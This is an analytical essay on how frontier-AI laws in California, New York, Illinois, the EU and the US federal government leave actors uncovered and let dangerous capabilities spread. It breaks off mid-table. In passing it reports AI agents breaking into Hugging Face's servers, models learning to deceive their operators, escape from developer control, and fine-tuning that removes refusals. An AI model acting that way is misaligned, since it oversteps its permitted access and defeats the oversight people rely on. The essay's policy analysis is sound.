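# Partial regulatory coverage and the spread of AI capabilities to uncovered actors

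## What partial coverage means and why regulators choose it

Most laws on advanced artificial intelligence bind only the few companies that spend the most on training models or earn the most from them. Such a law has partial coverage, meaning that it binds only some of the actors able to cause a hazard, called covered actors. The hazard is usually a capability that a model acquires in training and that someone could use to do harm, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. Uncovered actors can develop, pass on or use the same capability without any obligations under that law.

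California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is a law of this kind. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of training computation) and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires these developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe, reducing that risk, and securing the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and anyone who obtains them has the model.

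Anthropic, a San Francisco company with revenue far above California's threshold, released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 as a closed model, which outsiders can use only through a service Anthropic controls. In June, Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run on private machines. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested both models on 70 short hacking tasks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes their performance as similar. Zhipu is a spin-off of Tsinghua University, according to telecomlive's *China's Zhipu posts 132% rise in annual revenue on AI boom* (2026). Its 2025 revenue was about $105 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI revenue jumps 132% in first post-IPO report, missing estimates* (2026). That is roughly a fifth of California's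 threshold, so the main duties would not apply to Zhipu even if California could enforce them in China.

The difference between closed and published models matters because it affects safeguards, the measures meant to stop misuse. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban accounts and fix weaknesses as they are discovered. AISI points out that nobody can do this for every copy of a published model. People who have the weights can also often undo the model's trained refusals.

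GLM-5.2 equalled only a four-month-old closed model, Opus 4.6, and by June the frontier (the most capable models at a given time) had moved well past it. On longer simulated intrusions, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. A newer Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American government evaluation but remained far behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

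Nothing suggests that SB 53 led to GLM-5.2, since Zhipu was building GLM models well before the law existed. The model is an example of residual transmission, the spread of a capability that continues through uncovered actors after covered actors comply. Leakage is narrower because it counts only the extra activity among uncovered actors that the rule causes, as a share of the reduction among covered actors. If a rule led covered developers to cancel ten risky releases and uncovered developers to put out three more than they otherwise would have, leakage would be 30 percent.

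### Four ways of being outside a rule

An actor may be uncovered because it is too small. California's legislators left this gap on purpose. In their findings, they cite "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledge that models from such companies may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation. A company can also grow into coverage without any new law. Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of 954 million yuan for the half-year, five times the figure for the same period of 2025. Another year or two of growth at that pace would take Zhipu's revenue over $500 million.

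A developer in another jurisdiction can remain outside the rules however large it grows. It answers to another government, which may want to encourage what the first government is guarding against. The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "encourage open-source", though he also warned about AI's advance, as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reported. Strict rules may also drive developers abroad. To address this, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested applying the rules to the models that people in a jurisdiction can use, since companies want those customers and will comply to keep them. This should work tolerably well on a company that sells access. It is much less effective against a developer that posts its model for anyone to copy, because an attacker can download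 the model even if the developer does no business in his country.

Coverage can also depend on how a model is released. A law can bind a developer that sells a model as a service but exempt the same developer, fully or partly, if it publishes the weights. Supporters of such exemptions cite research, competition and cheap access. Commenting on a 2026 bill in the US Congress that follows SB 53's design, the blogger thezvi objects in *AI #179 Part 2* that a law cannot deal with catastrophic risk if it lets anyone publish any model as long as it is open. SB 53 itself counts making a model available for modification or copying as deployment, so a covered developer must produce a transparency report for an open release too.

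Finally, a rule may not cover an actor because of its place in the supply chain. A rule on developers does not cover the downstream modifiers who further train or alter a finished model, the hosts who store and distribute copies, or the users who run them. On Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable models, a search for "abliterated" (altered so that the model no longer refuses requests) returns more than 8,000 entries, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Britain had the opposite gap for years, because its government told existing regulators to govern AI at the point of use and left development unregulated. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) describe this gap in *From Turing to Tomorrow* and propose a regulator for only the most advanced development. The choice of point also affects enforcement. Khawam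 (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

These gaps overlap, and closing one may do nothing to close another. If California lowered its revenue threshold to $100 million, Zhipu would meet it, but very little would change in practice because the harder obstacle is that Zhipu is in China.

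"Uncovered" and "open-weight" mean different things. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind all offer open-weight models alongside their closed ones, as CBS News notes. SB 53 does not forbid this, because its weight-security duty applies to unreleased weights. A covered developer that has done its assessments and published its reports may lawfully release a model for download, which gives uncovered actors the model's capabilities. A small start-up may have no duties under the law and still offer its model only through a well-monitored service.

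### Why regulators bind only the largest developers

The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues is the early statement of the case. It lists 24 authors, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which the proposed rules would presumably have covered. They argue that particular abilities can appear unpredictably and quite suddenly as developers train larger models, and that a developer may not notice a dangerous one until after release. They add that safeguards on released models are imperfect, and that many more people can misuse a model than could build one, because using a trained model costs far less than creating one (tens of millions of dollars for the most advanced models in 2023).

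They therefore argue that regulators should act before release and treat every next-generation, state-of-the-art model as possibly dangerous, since nobody can tell beforehand which ones will be dangerous. A very large amount of training computation is a workable first sign of such a model. Regulators therefore set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which legal duties apply. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP and the European Union's is 10^25, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

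All of this assumes that new capabilities appear first among the developers with the most resources. The paper acknowledges that its proposed regime partly relies on highly capable models remaining expensive to develop. If millions of actors could make one, it says, regulators might do better to govern how models are used and protect society against dangerous uses. It also acknowledges that capabilities could quickly reach criminals and hostile governments, whom no regulator can bind. That is a good reason to begin by regulating the developers who get new capabilities first, but also a reason to doubt that regulating them will be enough.

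By 2025 the debate had shifted from regulating models to regulating companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that training computation is a poor and worsening guide to danger. They cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in an earlier California bill. As an illustration, they suggest covering firms that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Frontier firms change more slowly than their models, so legislators would need to revise such a threshold less often. American law already regulates banks and insurers largely at the company level.

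Supervision is also easier when there are few firms to supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier firms in the United States, and they consider regulators' time and technical competence scarcer than money. Broader coverage would spread the few officials who understand the technology across hundreds of companies that pose little danger.

Compliance costs are another reason to exempt small firms, because much of the work of writing a safety plan or commissioning an outside assessment costs about the same whatever the firm's size. A hypothetical cost of $5 million a year would be 1 percent of revenue for a company at California's revenue threshold, but nearly 5 percent for one of Zhipu's size in 2025. Exempting small firms therefore protects competition as well as the firms themselves. Anderljung and colleagues worried that licensing could concentrate power in the companies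 that hold the licences.

Regulating uses, the main alternative, can be more burdensome even though it looks less so. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for any AI system with a material influence on decisions such as hiring. A business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write one, because the platform's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement. Rules on use also come too late for some risks. For example, a model may learn in training to deceive the people who run it, which users can hardly detect, let alone fix.

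Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a rule on large firms will cover too little if models well behind the frontier become able to help many people build biological weapons. They argue that the rule would remain necessary because the most advanced developers would still create distinctive risks. This seems right, but it defends the rule only as one part of a policy and doesn't close the gap in coverage. They say they have no very good answer for how to regulate everything behind the frontier, though they recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

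### Preventing, delaying or moving a hazard

Whether partial coverage is good enough depends on what happens to the hazard once covered actors comply. The rule prevents the hazard if the harmful use never becomes possible, or never becomes likely, through any actor. It delays the hazard if the same use becomes possible later through an uncovered actor. It moves the hazard if the activity shifts to uncovered actors with no useful gain in time or safety. High leakage is a sign that the hazard has moved, but a hazard can also arrive late without leakage because uncovered developers were going to catch up anyway.

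Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 look like a case of delay. On AISI's short tasks, the lag between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its appearance in a model from a later group was about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later estimated a somewhat longer lag for a newer GLM model. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. The delay helps only if defenders use it, and a few months is not long to repair the software of a hospital or a water company.

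A rule on Anthropic can keep a capability guarded at its source while Zhipu catches up, whereas a careless frontier developer might have let it out on the first day. California's law did not cause Zhipu's lag, so the delay due to the rule can be at most about as long as that lag, unless the rule also makes copying harder, for instance by preventing theft of the weights. The delay due to the rule will be shorter if the developer would have guarded the model anyway, and the findings in SB 53 say that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily.

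Gaps in coverage matter less for some regulatory aims than for stopping the spread of a capability. Legislators said they intended SB 53 to create more transparency, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say that reducing uncertainty about the risks is arguably the main task of frontier regulation for now. A government that wants early warning can get much of it from the few firms that see new capabilities first, even if those capabilities later appear elsewhere.

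Preventing accidents inside large firms is another such aim. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the servers of Hugging Face. That hazard arose at a very large developer, so regulating Zhipu would not have reduced it. danielms (2026) takes this reasoning furthest in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, arguing that the gravest danger is AI systems improving themselves inside frontier laboratories. He argues that current open-weight models are not capable of this and that developers behind the frontier lack the computing power. He discloses that he works for a company that serves open-weight models. His argument holds only while these models and developers remain far behind the frontier.

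One statute can pursue several of these aims at once. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes both expert help with making weapons and a model's escape from its developer's control. Any copy of a sufficiently capable model can give expert help, so an uncovered developer with a comparable model can undo much of what the law achieves against that risk. Loss of control is, for now, mostly a concern where the most capable systems are trained and run, so the summaries of internal risk that large developers must regularly send the state would be as useful against it whether or not Zhipu filed one.

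## Who the current rules bind and who falls outside them

Four statutes impose duties on AI developers based on how powerful a model they train: the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. All four statutes use training computation to identify the most powerful models, but they differ on whether a developer's revenue matters and on how they treat developers abroad and those who modify models.

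### The European Union's two tiers

The lower tier of the AI Act's model rules covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks competently and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally classify a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The Commission, the EU's executive body, will follow these guidelines when it enforces the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers (those who put a model on the EU market under their own name) must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

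The upper tier is for models with systemic risk, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 of the Act creates a presumption that a model belongs in this tier if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. Providers of models in this tier must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends.

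Neither tier depends on revenue. The Commission has enforced these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model does not belong in the upper tier. The European Commission will not accept the model's safeguards as a reason, which seems right because safeguards can fail. It will accept evidence that the model is not among the most advanced at the time of notification, and it expects that standard to rise as capabilities improve. Because the test is relative, two models equally able to help an attacker could carry different duties if one came out two years later, when better models existed.

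The Act's open-source exemption covers only some duties. Providers that qualify don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators, document the model for companies building on it, or, if they are foreign, appoint a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. A provider can't use the exemption if it charges for the model, or if its licence forbids commercial use or makes companies with many users obtain a separate licence. Most importantly for dangerous capabilities, the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

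The rule for downstream modifiers leaves a much larger gap. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the original used 6×10^25 FLOP, a modifier could use almost 2×10^25 without meeting that criterion, which is nearly twice the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk in a model trained from scratch. (If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25.) The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

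The Act also has a gap in its coverage of internal use. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service. But a laboratory that used a powerful model only for its own research, and sold nothing that depended on it, could fairly argue that the model rules did not yet apply.

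### Three state laws with nearly the same definitions

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer also has more than $500 million in revenue, counting its affiliates. The law's main duties apply only to large frontier developers.

Other frontier developers have lighter duties. They must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who warn of serious danger. The transparency report need only include the developer's website, a way to get in touch, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.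 Only large frontier developers must also summarize their risk assessments.

The law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation also apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hid a critical safety incident would break the law but would not face these penalties. An employee it had punished for speaking up could still sue.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same two thresholds. The original version used computation to decide which developers had the heavier duties. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment replaced this with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A laboratory with little revenue is therefore exempt from the heavier duties,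 however much computation it uses.

New York has some requirements that California doesn't. Frontier developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts before they can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

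Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it requires annual independent audits, which the other two states do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework from 2028, and the first audits are due that year. As in the other two states, the civil penalties for breaking the safety and reporting duties apply only to large frontier developers.

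The second and third state laws added duties for much the same few companies. A developer that is too small or uses too little computation to be covered by California's law is exempt from the other two for the same reason.

### The federal government's voluntary arrangements

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order outlining a voluntary programme in which companies submit advanced models for government review (The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). In early August, the White House finalised the framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but it had no plans to publish it (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The public knows about the framework's coverage through journalists, most of whose sources are unnamed.

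The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) gave the most detailed account. It reported that the framework asks for pre-release testing only of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, as measured by benchmarks. Open-weight models from American companies such as Nvidia are exempt, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, said officials had told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be tested either. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*, did not distinguish between countries. If these reports are right, a developer based anywhere can avoid testing under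 the framework by publishing its model's weights.

The framework's trigger has an advantage over those in the four statutes because it depends on what a model can do, so a small model that was very good at hacking could in principle qualify. But the people who described the framework to Ramkumar said companies and officials might disagree about what counts as state of the art. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to. The exemption for open models also removes the test where it could do the most good, since a developer can still fix a closed model after release but can't fix copies of an open model that others have downloaded.

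The programme is voluntary, but the companies it reaches are under pressure to take part. Industry executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky if safety concerns arose later. A developer that never expects to deal with the American government doesn't have that worry.

Six large AI companies also signed a voluntary accord in September 2026. Such an accord covers only its signatories, and nobody can enforce it in court.

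Proposals for binding federal rules also differ in whom they would cover. Five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on permanent testing for the most advanced American-made models, according to The Business Times. That testing would leave out Chinese developers by design. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models, The Straits Times reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent agency modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act and a draft bill from Anthropic are also still proposals and bind nobody yet. A federal law could displace the state rules, and SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that preempts it.

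The main instruments stood as follows in early October 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Trigger | Main duties | Who falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Law | Capabilities matching the most advanced models (presumed above 10^25 FLOP), or designation by the Commission | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risk, report incidents, secure the model | Narrow models, most modifiers, models that never reach the EU market |
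| California SB 53 | Law | 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties also need revenue over $500 million | All frontier developers: basic transparency and incident reports. Large ones: safety framework and risk assessments | Developers below 10^26 FLOP; smaller frontier developers escape the heavier duties and the civil penalties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Law, effective January 2027 | Same as California | Similar to California, with 72-hour incident reports and disclosure statements | Same as California, plus academic research at the state's universities and models with no link to New York |
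| Illinois SB 315 | Law, effective January 2027 | Same as California | Similar to New York, with annual audits of large developers from 2028 | Same as California |
| Federal testing framework | Voluntary and unpublished; known from press reports | Closed American model with state-of-the-art hacking ability | Submit the model for testing before release | Open-weight models, foreign developers, models dangerous in other ways |

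### Five hypothetical developers

Everything in the table applies to an American company with $10 billion in revenue that trains a model with 3×10^26 FLOP and sells access to it worldwide. The company must evaluate the model and report to the Commission in Europe, publish a safety framework in California and New York, and pay for an audit in Illinois from 2028. If the model is good enough at hacking, the White House will expect to test it. The state laws also require the company to regularly summarise the risks from its internal use of the model.

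Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 2×10^26 FLOP but has only $40 million in revenue, because it has raised $3 billion from investors and has barely started selling. Money from investors is not ordinarily revenue, so the laboratory is a frontier developer in all three states but not a large one. It must file limited transparency reports and report incidents, but it faces no civil penalty for failing to report. The EU makes no allowance for low revenue, so the laboratory has the full set of systemic-risk duties if it offers its model there. A revenue test makes sense for a start-up that can't afford a compliance department, but this one can afford a training run of 2×10^26 FLOP. A test based on research spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, would cover it.

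A foreign developer that publishes its model's weights can be bound by EU rules but not by US ones. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 5×10^25 FLOP and posts it on a public hub under a free licence. The company has no duties in California, New York or Illinois, because it used half the computation at which their laws apply. The federal framework also exempts it. In the EU, it has the full systemic-risk duties, because the European Commission counts a free download there as putting a model on the market and the open-source exemption does not apply above the systemic-risk threshold.

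The Chinese company's European duties may have little practical effect. It would be hard to collect a fine from a company with no business in Europe, and a fine would not remove copies already downloaded. The company could also state clearly that it does not allow distribution or use in the EU. A European firm that built the model into a product would then become the model's provider, but a criminal who downloaded it at home would not. The hub that stores the weights is not the provider in either case, because the Commission assigns that role to the developer who uploads the model. Since the Act covers supply in the course of a commercial activity, a purely non-commercial group that published a model might have no provider duties.

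A small firm downloads this Chinese model and fine-tunes it with 10^22 FLOP, making it better at hacking and removing its refusals. That is about one five-thousandth of the computation used to train the original model, far below the one third that would normally make the firm a provider in Europe. The firm isn't a frontier developer in California or New York either, where a frontier developer must itself have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Few or none of the duties in the table apply to it. The European Commission could argue that the change significantly raised the model's systemic risk, however little computation it used, but the Commission has told developers that fine-tuning will make them providers only in exceptional cases.

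The European Commission's reasoning leaves some responsibility with the Chinese company. The Commission set the threshold at one third partly because it believes an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications would change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee and plan for smaller modifications. That would help if the provider complied and could still act on a model it had already given away.

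Finally, none of the instruments in the table applies to the developer of a model that designs proteins or viral genomes and took only 10^22 FLOP to train. The model was trained with too little computation for any of the statutes to cover it, but more computation would probably not change the result in Europe. The guidelines give a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP as an example of a model outside the rules, because it does only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission could not designate the biology model either, since designation is for general-purpose models. The three state laws likewise cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general output. Yet each of these laws lists help with biological weapons among the first dangers in its definition of catastrophic risk. Other laws on pathogens or weapons may still apply to the developer.

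### Falling below a line without becoming safer

A developer can stay under a threshold without lying about its model, because the rules on counting computation allow a margin of error. In the EU, developers may use any estimation method that is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A developer could therefore report 8×10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, when the true number was 10.4×10^24, which is above it. Few developers will fall within this narrow range by accident, but one could aim for it.

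Which computation counts toward the threshold matters more. Many developers now train models partly on synthetic data, which other models generate. The EU counts the computation used to generate that data, PPC Land reports. The three state laws mention the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications, but not the generation of data. If a developer used 4×10^25 FLOP to generate data and 8×10^25 to train on it, the total would be 1.2×10^26. On a narrow reading of the state laws, only the 8×10^25 would count, and the developer would not be a frontier developer. None of the four statutes sets a threshold for the computation a model uses when it answers questions. Letting a smaller model work longer on each problem can make it more capable without adding to the training count.

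Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, is a cheaper way to get a capability. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 3×10^26 FLOP and distils much of its hacking skill into a small one with 3×10^25. The small model has its own training run, so it seems to fall below the state threshold. This would apply even to the largest developers, because the states require frameworks and transparency reports only for frontier models. The European Commission, by contrast, treats a provider's later development of a model, apparently including distillation by that provider, as part of the same model's lifecycle. An outside company can also distil a model without permission, which American officials accuse Moonshot of doing.

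Corporate structure can also keep a laboratory outside the state laws. These laws count the revenue of all companies under common control, so a large company cannot avoid them by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary. But a company with a large minority stake and no control is not an affiliate, so its revenue does not count. The laboratory in the example above could have a very rich backer and still be a small developer under the law.

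The affiliate rule also applies to revenue but not to computation. If one company trained a base model with 8×10^25 FLOP and a sister company trained it further with 5×10^25, the finished model would exceed 10^26. But California and New York count a company as a frontier developer only if it has used that much itself, and neither company would have, though I would not advise anyone to rely on this.

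 SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and a judge could easily see two sister companies as one developer.

The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a frontier developer that passes $500 million in February 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. A fast-growing developer can therefore go nearly a year without the heavier duties, which is a long time compared with the four-month lag that AISI measured.

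### Whether regulators can move the lines

Defenders of thresholds reply that a threshold is only a first filter that lets most developers see quickly that they have nothing to do, so regulators can look harder at the few that remain. The European Commission calls training computation an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities, but considers it the most suitable one for now. Developers can estimate training computation before training starts, whereas a test of dangerous capability usually has to wait until the model exists.

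This reply is strongest in Europe, where the Commission can change the thresholds or add benchmarks through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. It can also designate an individual general-purpose model that falls below 10^25 FLOP, which partly addresses the problem of small but capable models. But the Commission has to find the model first, and designation doesn't cover narrow biology models or the many people who modify a model slightly.

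Unlike the Commission, officials in California, New York and Illinois cannot designate an individual dangerous model that falls below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's new AI office can require more reporting and will recommend changes to the law from 2028. Illinois will receive its first recommendations by 2029.

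California's review is also meant to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on "foundation models at the frontier". As the frontier advances, that purpose is a reason to raise the threshold, even if models just behind it have become dangerous. The legislature acknowledges that danger in the law's findings but leaves it to later legislation.

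## Models of when partial coverage contains a hazard

A legislature can leave a threshold at 10^26 FLOP for years while the computation needed to build a given capability keeps falling. Simple formal models, some borrowed from economics and epidemiology, help show when a rule on the largest developers still contains a hazard under those conditions. The worked examples below use invented budgets, probabilities and network sizes, and only the growth rates come from published estimates.

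### Why leaders stay ahead while capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the money that a developer spends on training computation. Hardware price performance, f_h, converts an investment of i dollars into a budget of b operations, so b = f_h(i). Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts that budget into performance, so p = f_a(b). Together these give:

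p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, because chips do more operations per dollar and better training methods get more performance from each operation. Performance is directly measurable, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the AI model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems. Pilz and colleagues assume that a capability appears once performance passes a certain level.

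Rising efficiency has two effects. Through the access effect, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Through the performance effect, a given budget buys more performance each year, so the developers who spend the most keep advancing.

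Pilz and colleagues use an example with three actors to show how the effects combine. At first, none of the actors can reach a "Capability X". As efficiency improves, a large investor reaches it first. After more improvement, a secondary actor with a moderate budget trains a model with the same capability, and eventually an individual can too. By then the large investor has gone far beyond X and may have found other capabilities, some of them dangerous.

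Suppose X would cost $2 billion today, and the large investor can spend $1 billion on a training run, the secondary actor $50 million and the individual $50,000. AI chips' performance per dollar has grown about 1.49x a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, a low-to-middling estimate, the cost of a given capability falls about 4.5x a year. The large investor would then reach X in under six months, the secondary actor in about two and a half years and the individual in about seven years.

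In this example, the gap in years between any two actors is the logarithm of the ratio of their budgets, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which cost falls each year. For budgets of $1 billion and $50 million, the gap is two years. Faster progress shortens this gap but also puts the leader further ahead in performance.

These results depend on three simplifying assumptions, which Pilz and colleagues later relax. One is that budgets stay constant. The largest developers have increased their spending much faster than others, and Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5x a year. If the large investor's budget grew at that rate and the secondary actor's stayed at $50 million, the gap for capabilities first reached two years from now would be about 3.7 years. Another assumption is that everyone benefits equally from better methods. Leading developers now publish much less about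 their methods than they did in 2019, which also widens the gap.

The third assumption is that actors can use only the models they train themselves. When it fails, the gap can close almost at once. A developer may publish its weights, a thief may steal them, or a competitor may train on a closed model's outputs. AISI measured a gap of about four months between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, which suggests that these routes matter. With training costs falling 4.5x a year, a developer relying on cheaper training alone would have to spend about three-fifths as much as the leader to be only four months behind. Zhipu seems unlikely to have spent anything close to that share of Anthropic's budget. Either efficiency is improving much faster than 3x a year or Zhipu had other help, and probably both are true.

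Once a model's weights are published, an actor who wants its capabilities has to pay only to run it, not to train it. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips used for AI) to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. In the three-actor example, the individual could have X on the day of release instead of seven years later, if he could rent a few GPUs.

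A performance ceiling also helps followers, but more slowly. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on the task now barely improves accuracy. When leaders reach such a ceiling, the performance effect weakens while the access effect continues, so everyone else catches up. Ceilings can also be practical. If a model already gives an attacker all the help he needs for a particular crime, a better model adds little to that danger, and the leader's advantage matters only for defence.

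That advantage could still be large, because even near a ceiling leaders can run many more copies of their models to look for weaknesses in software. But Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields may favour the attacker. For instance, even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker predictor.

They conclude that overseeing large investors can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", if those risks come from the most capable models. Specialised biology models can be an exception. AlphaFold, a leading protein predictor, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year.

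### How fast a fixed threshold erodes

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to build today, which is California's threshold, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the requirement is 10^26/g^t, which drops below the European threshold of 10^25 once t exceeds ln 10 / ln g. This takes about 2.1 years at 3x a year and about 1.3 years at 6x. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar hardware example. If a model took 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) to train in 2022, 3x annual progress would cut that to about 1,000 by 2024.

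Estimates of g vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found improvements of roughly 2x to 6x a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3x, but bases this on the falling price of running models, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. They placed 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models, each built with one training recipe at several sizes, to measure how capability increases with training computation. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training computation.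 Among the best models, capability at a given amount of computation rose by 0.297 units a year. Together, these rates give a yearly reduction factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The weak point is k, which Ho and colleagues estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a rate of 4x a year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20x. Allowing for this and for statistical error, they give a range of 1x to 50x, and at 1x the threshold would not erode.

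Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal newsletter post, offers a best guess of 10x, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. Its author admits that his answer might vary for arbitrary reasons. The estimate is uncertain because developers often don't disclose how much computation they used, benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, and most estimates leave out much of the progress in later stages of training. He also accepts that one of his earlier estimates could be up to nine times too high, because he assumed that all laboratories were equally efficient at any given time.

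The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computation that any model has used to reach each of several capability levels. The results imply that the computation needed to reach a given level halves every two months. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion calls this an overestimate but also considers 3× per year too low for catch-up progress.

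| Estimate | Yearly fall in the computation required | Time to fall tenfold |
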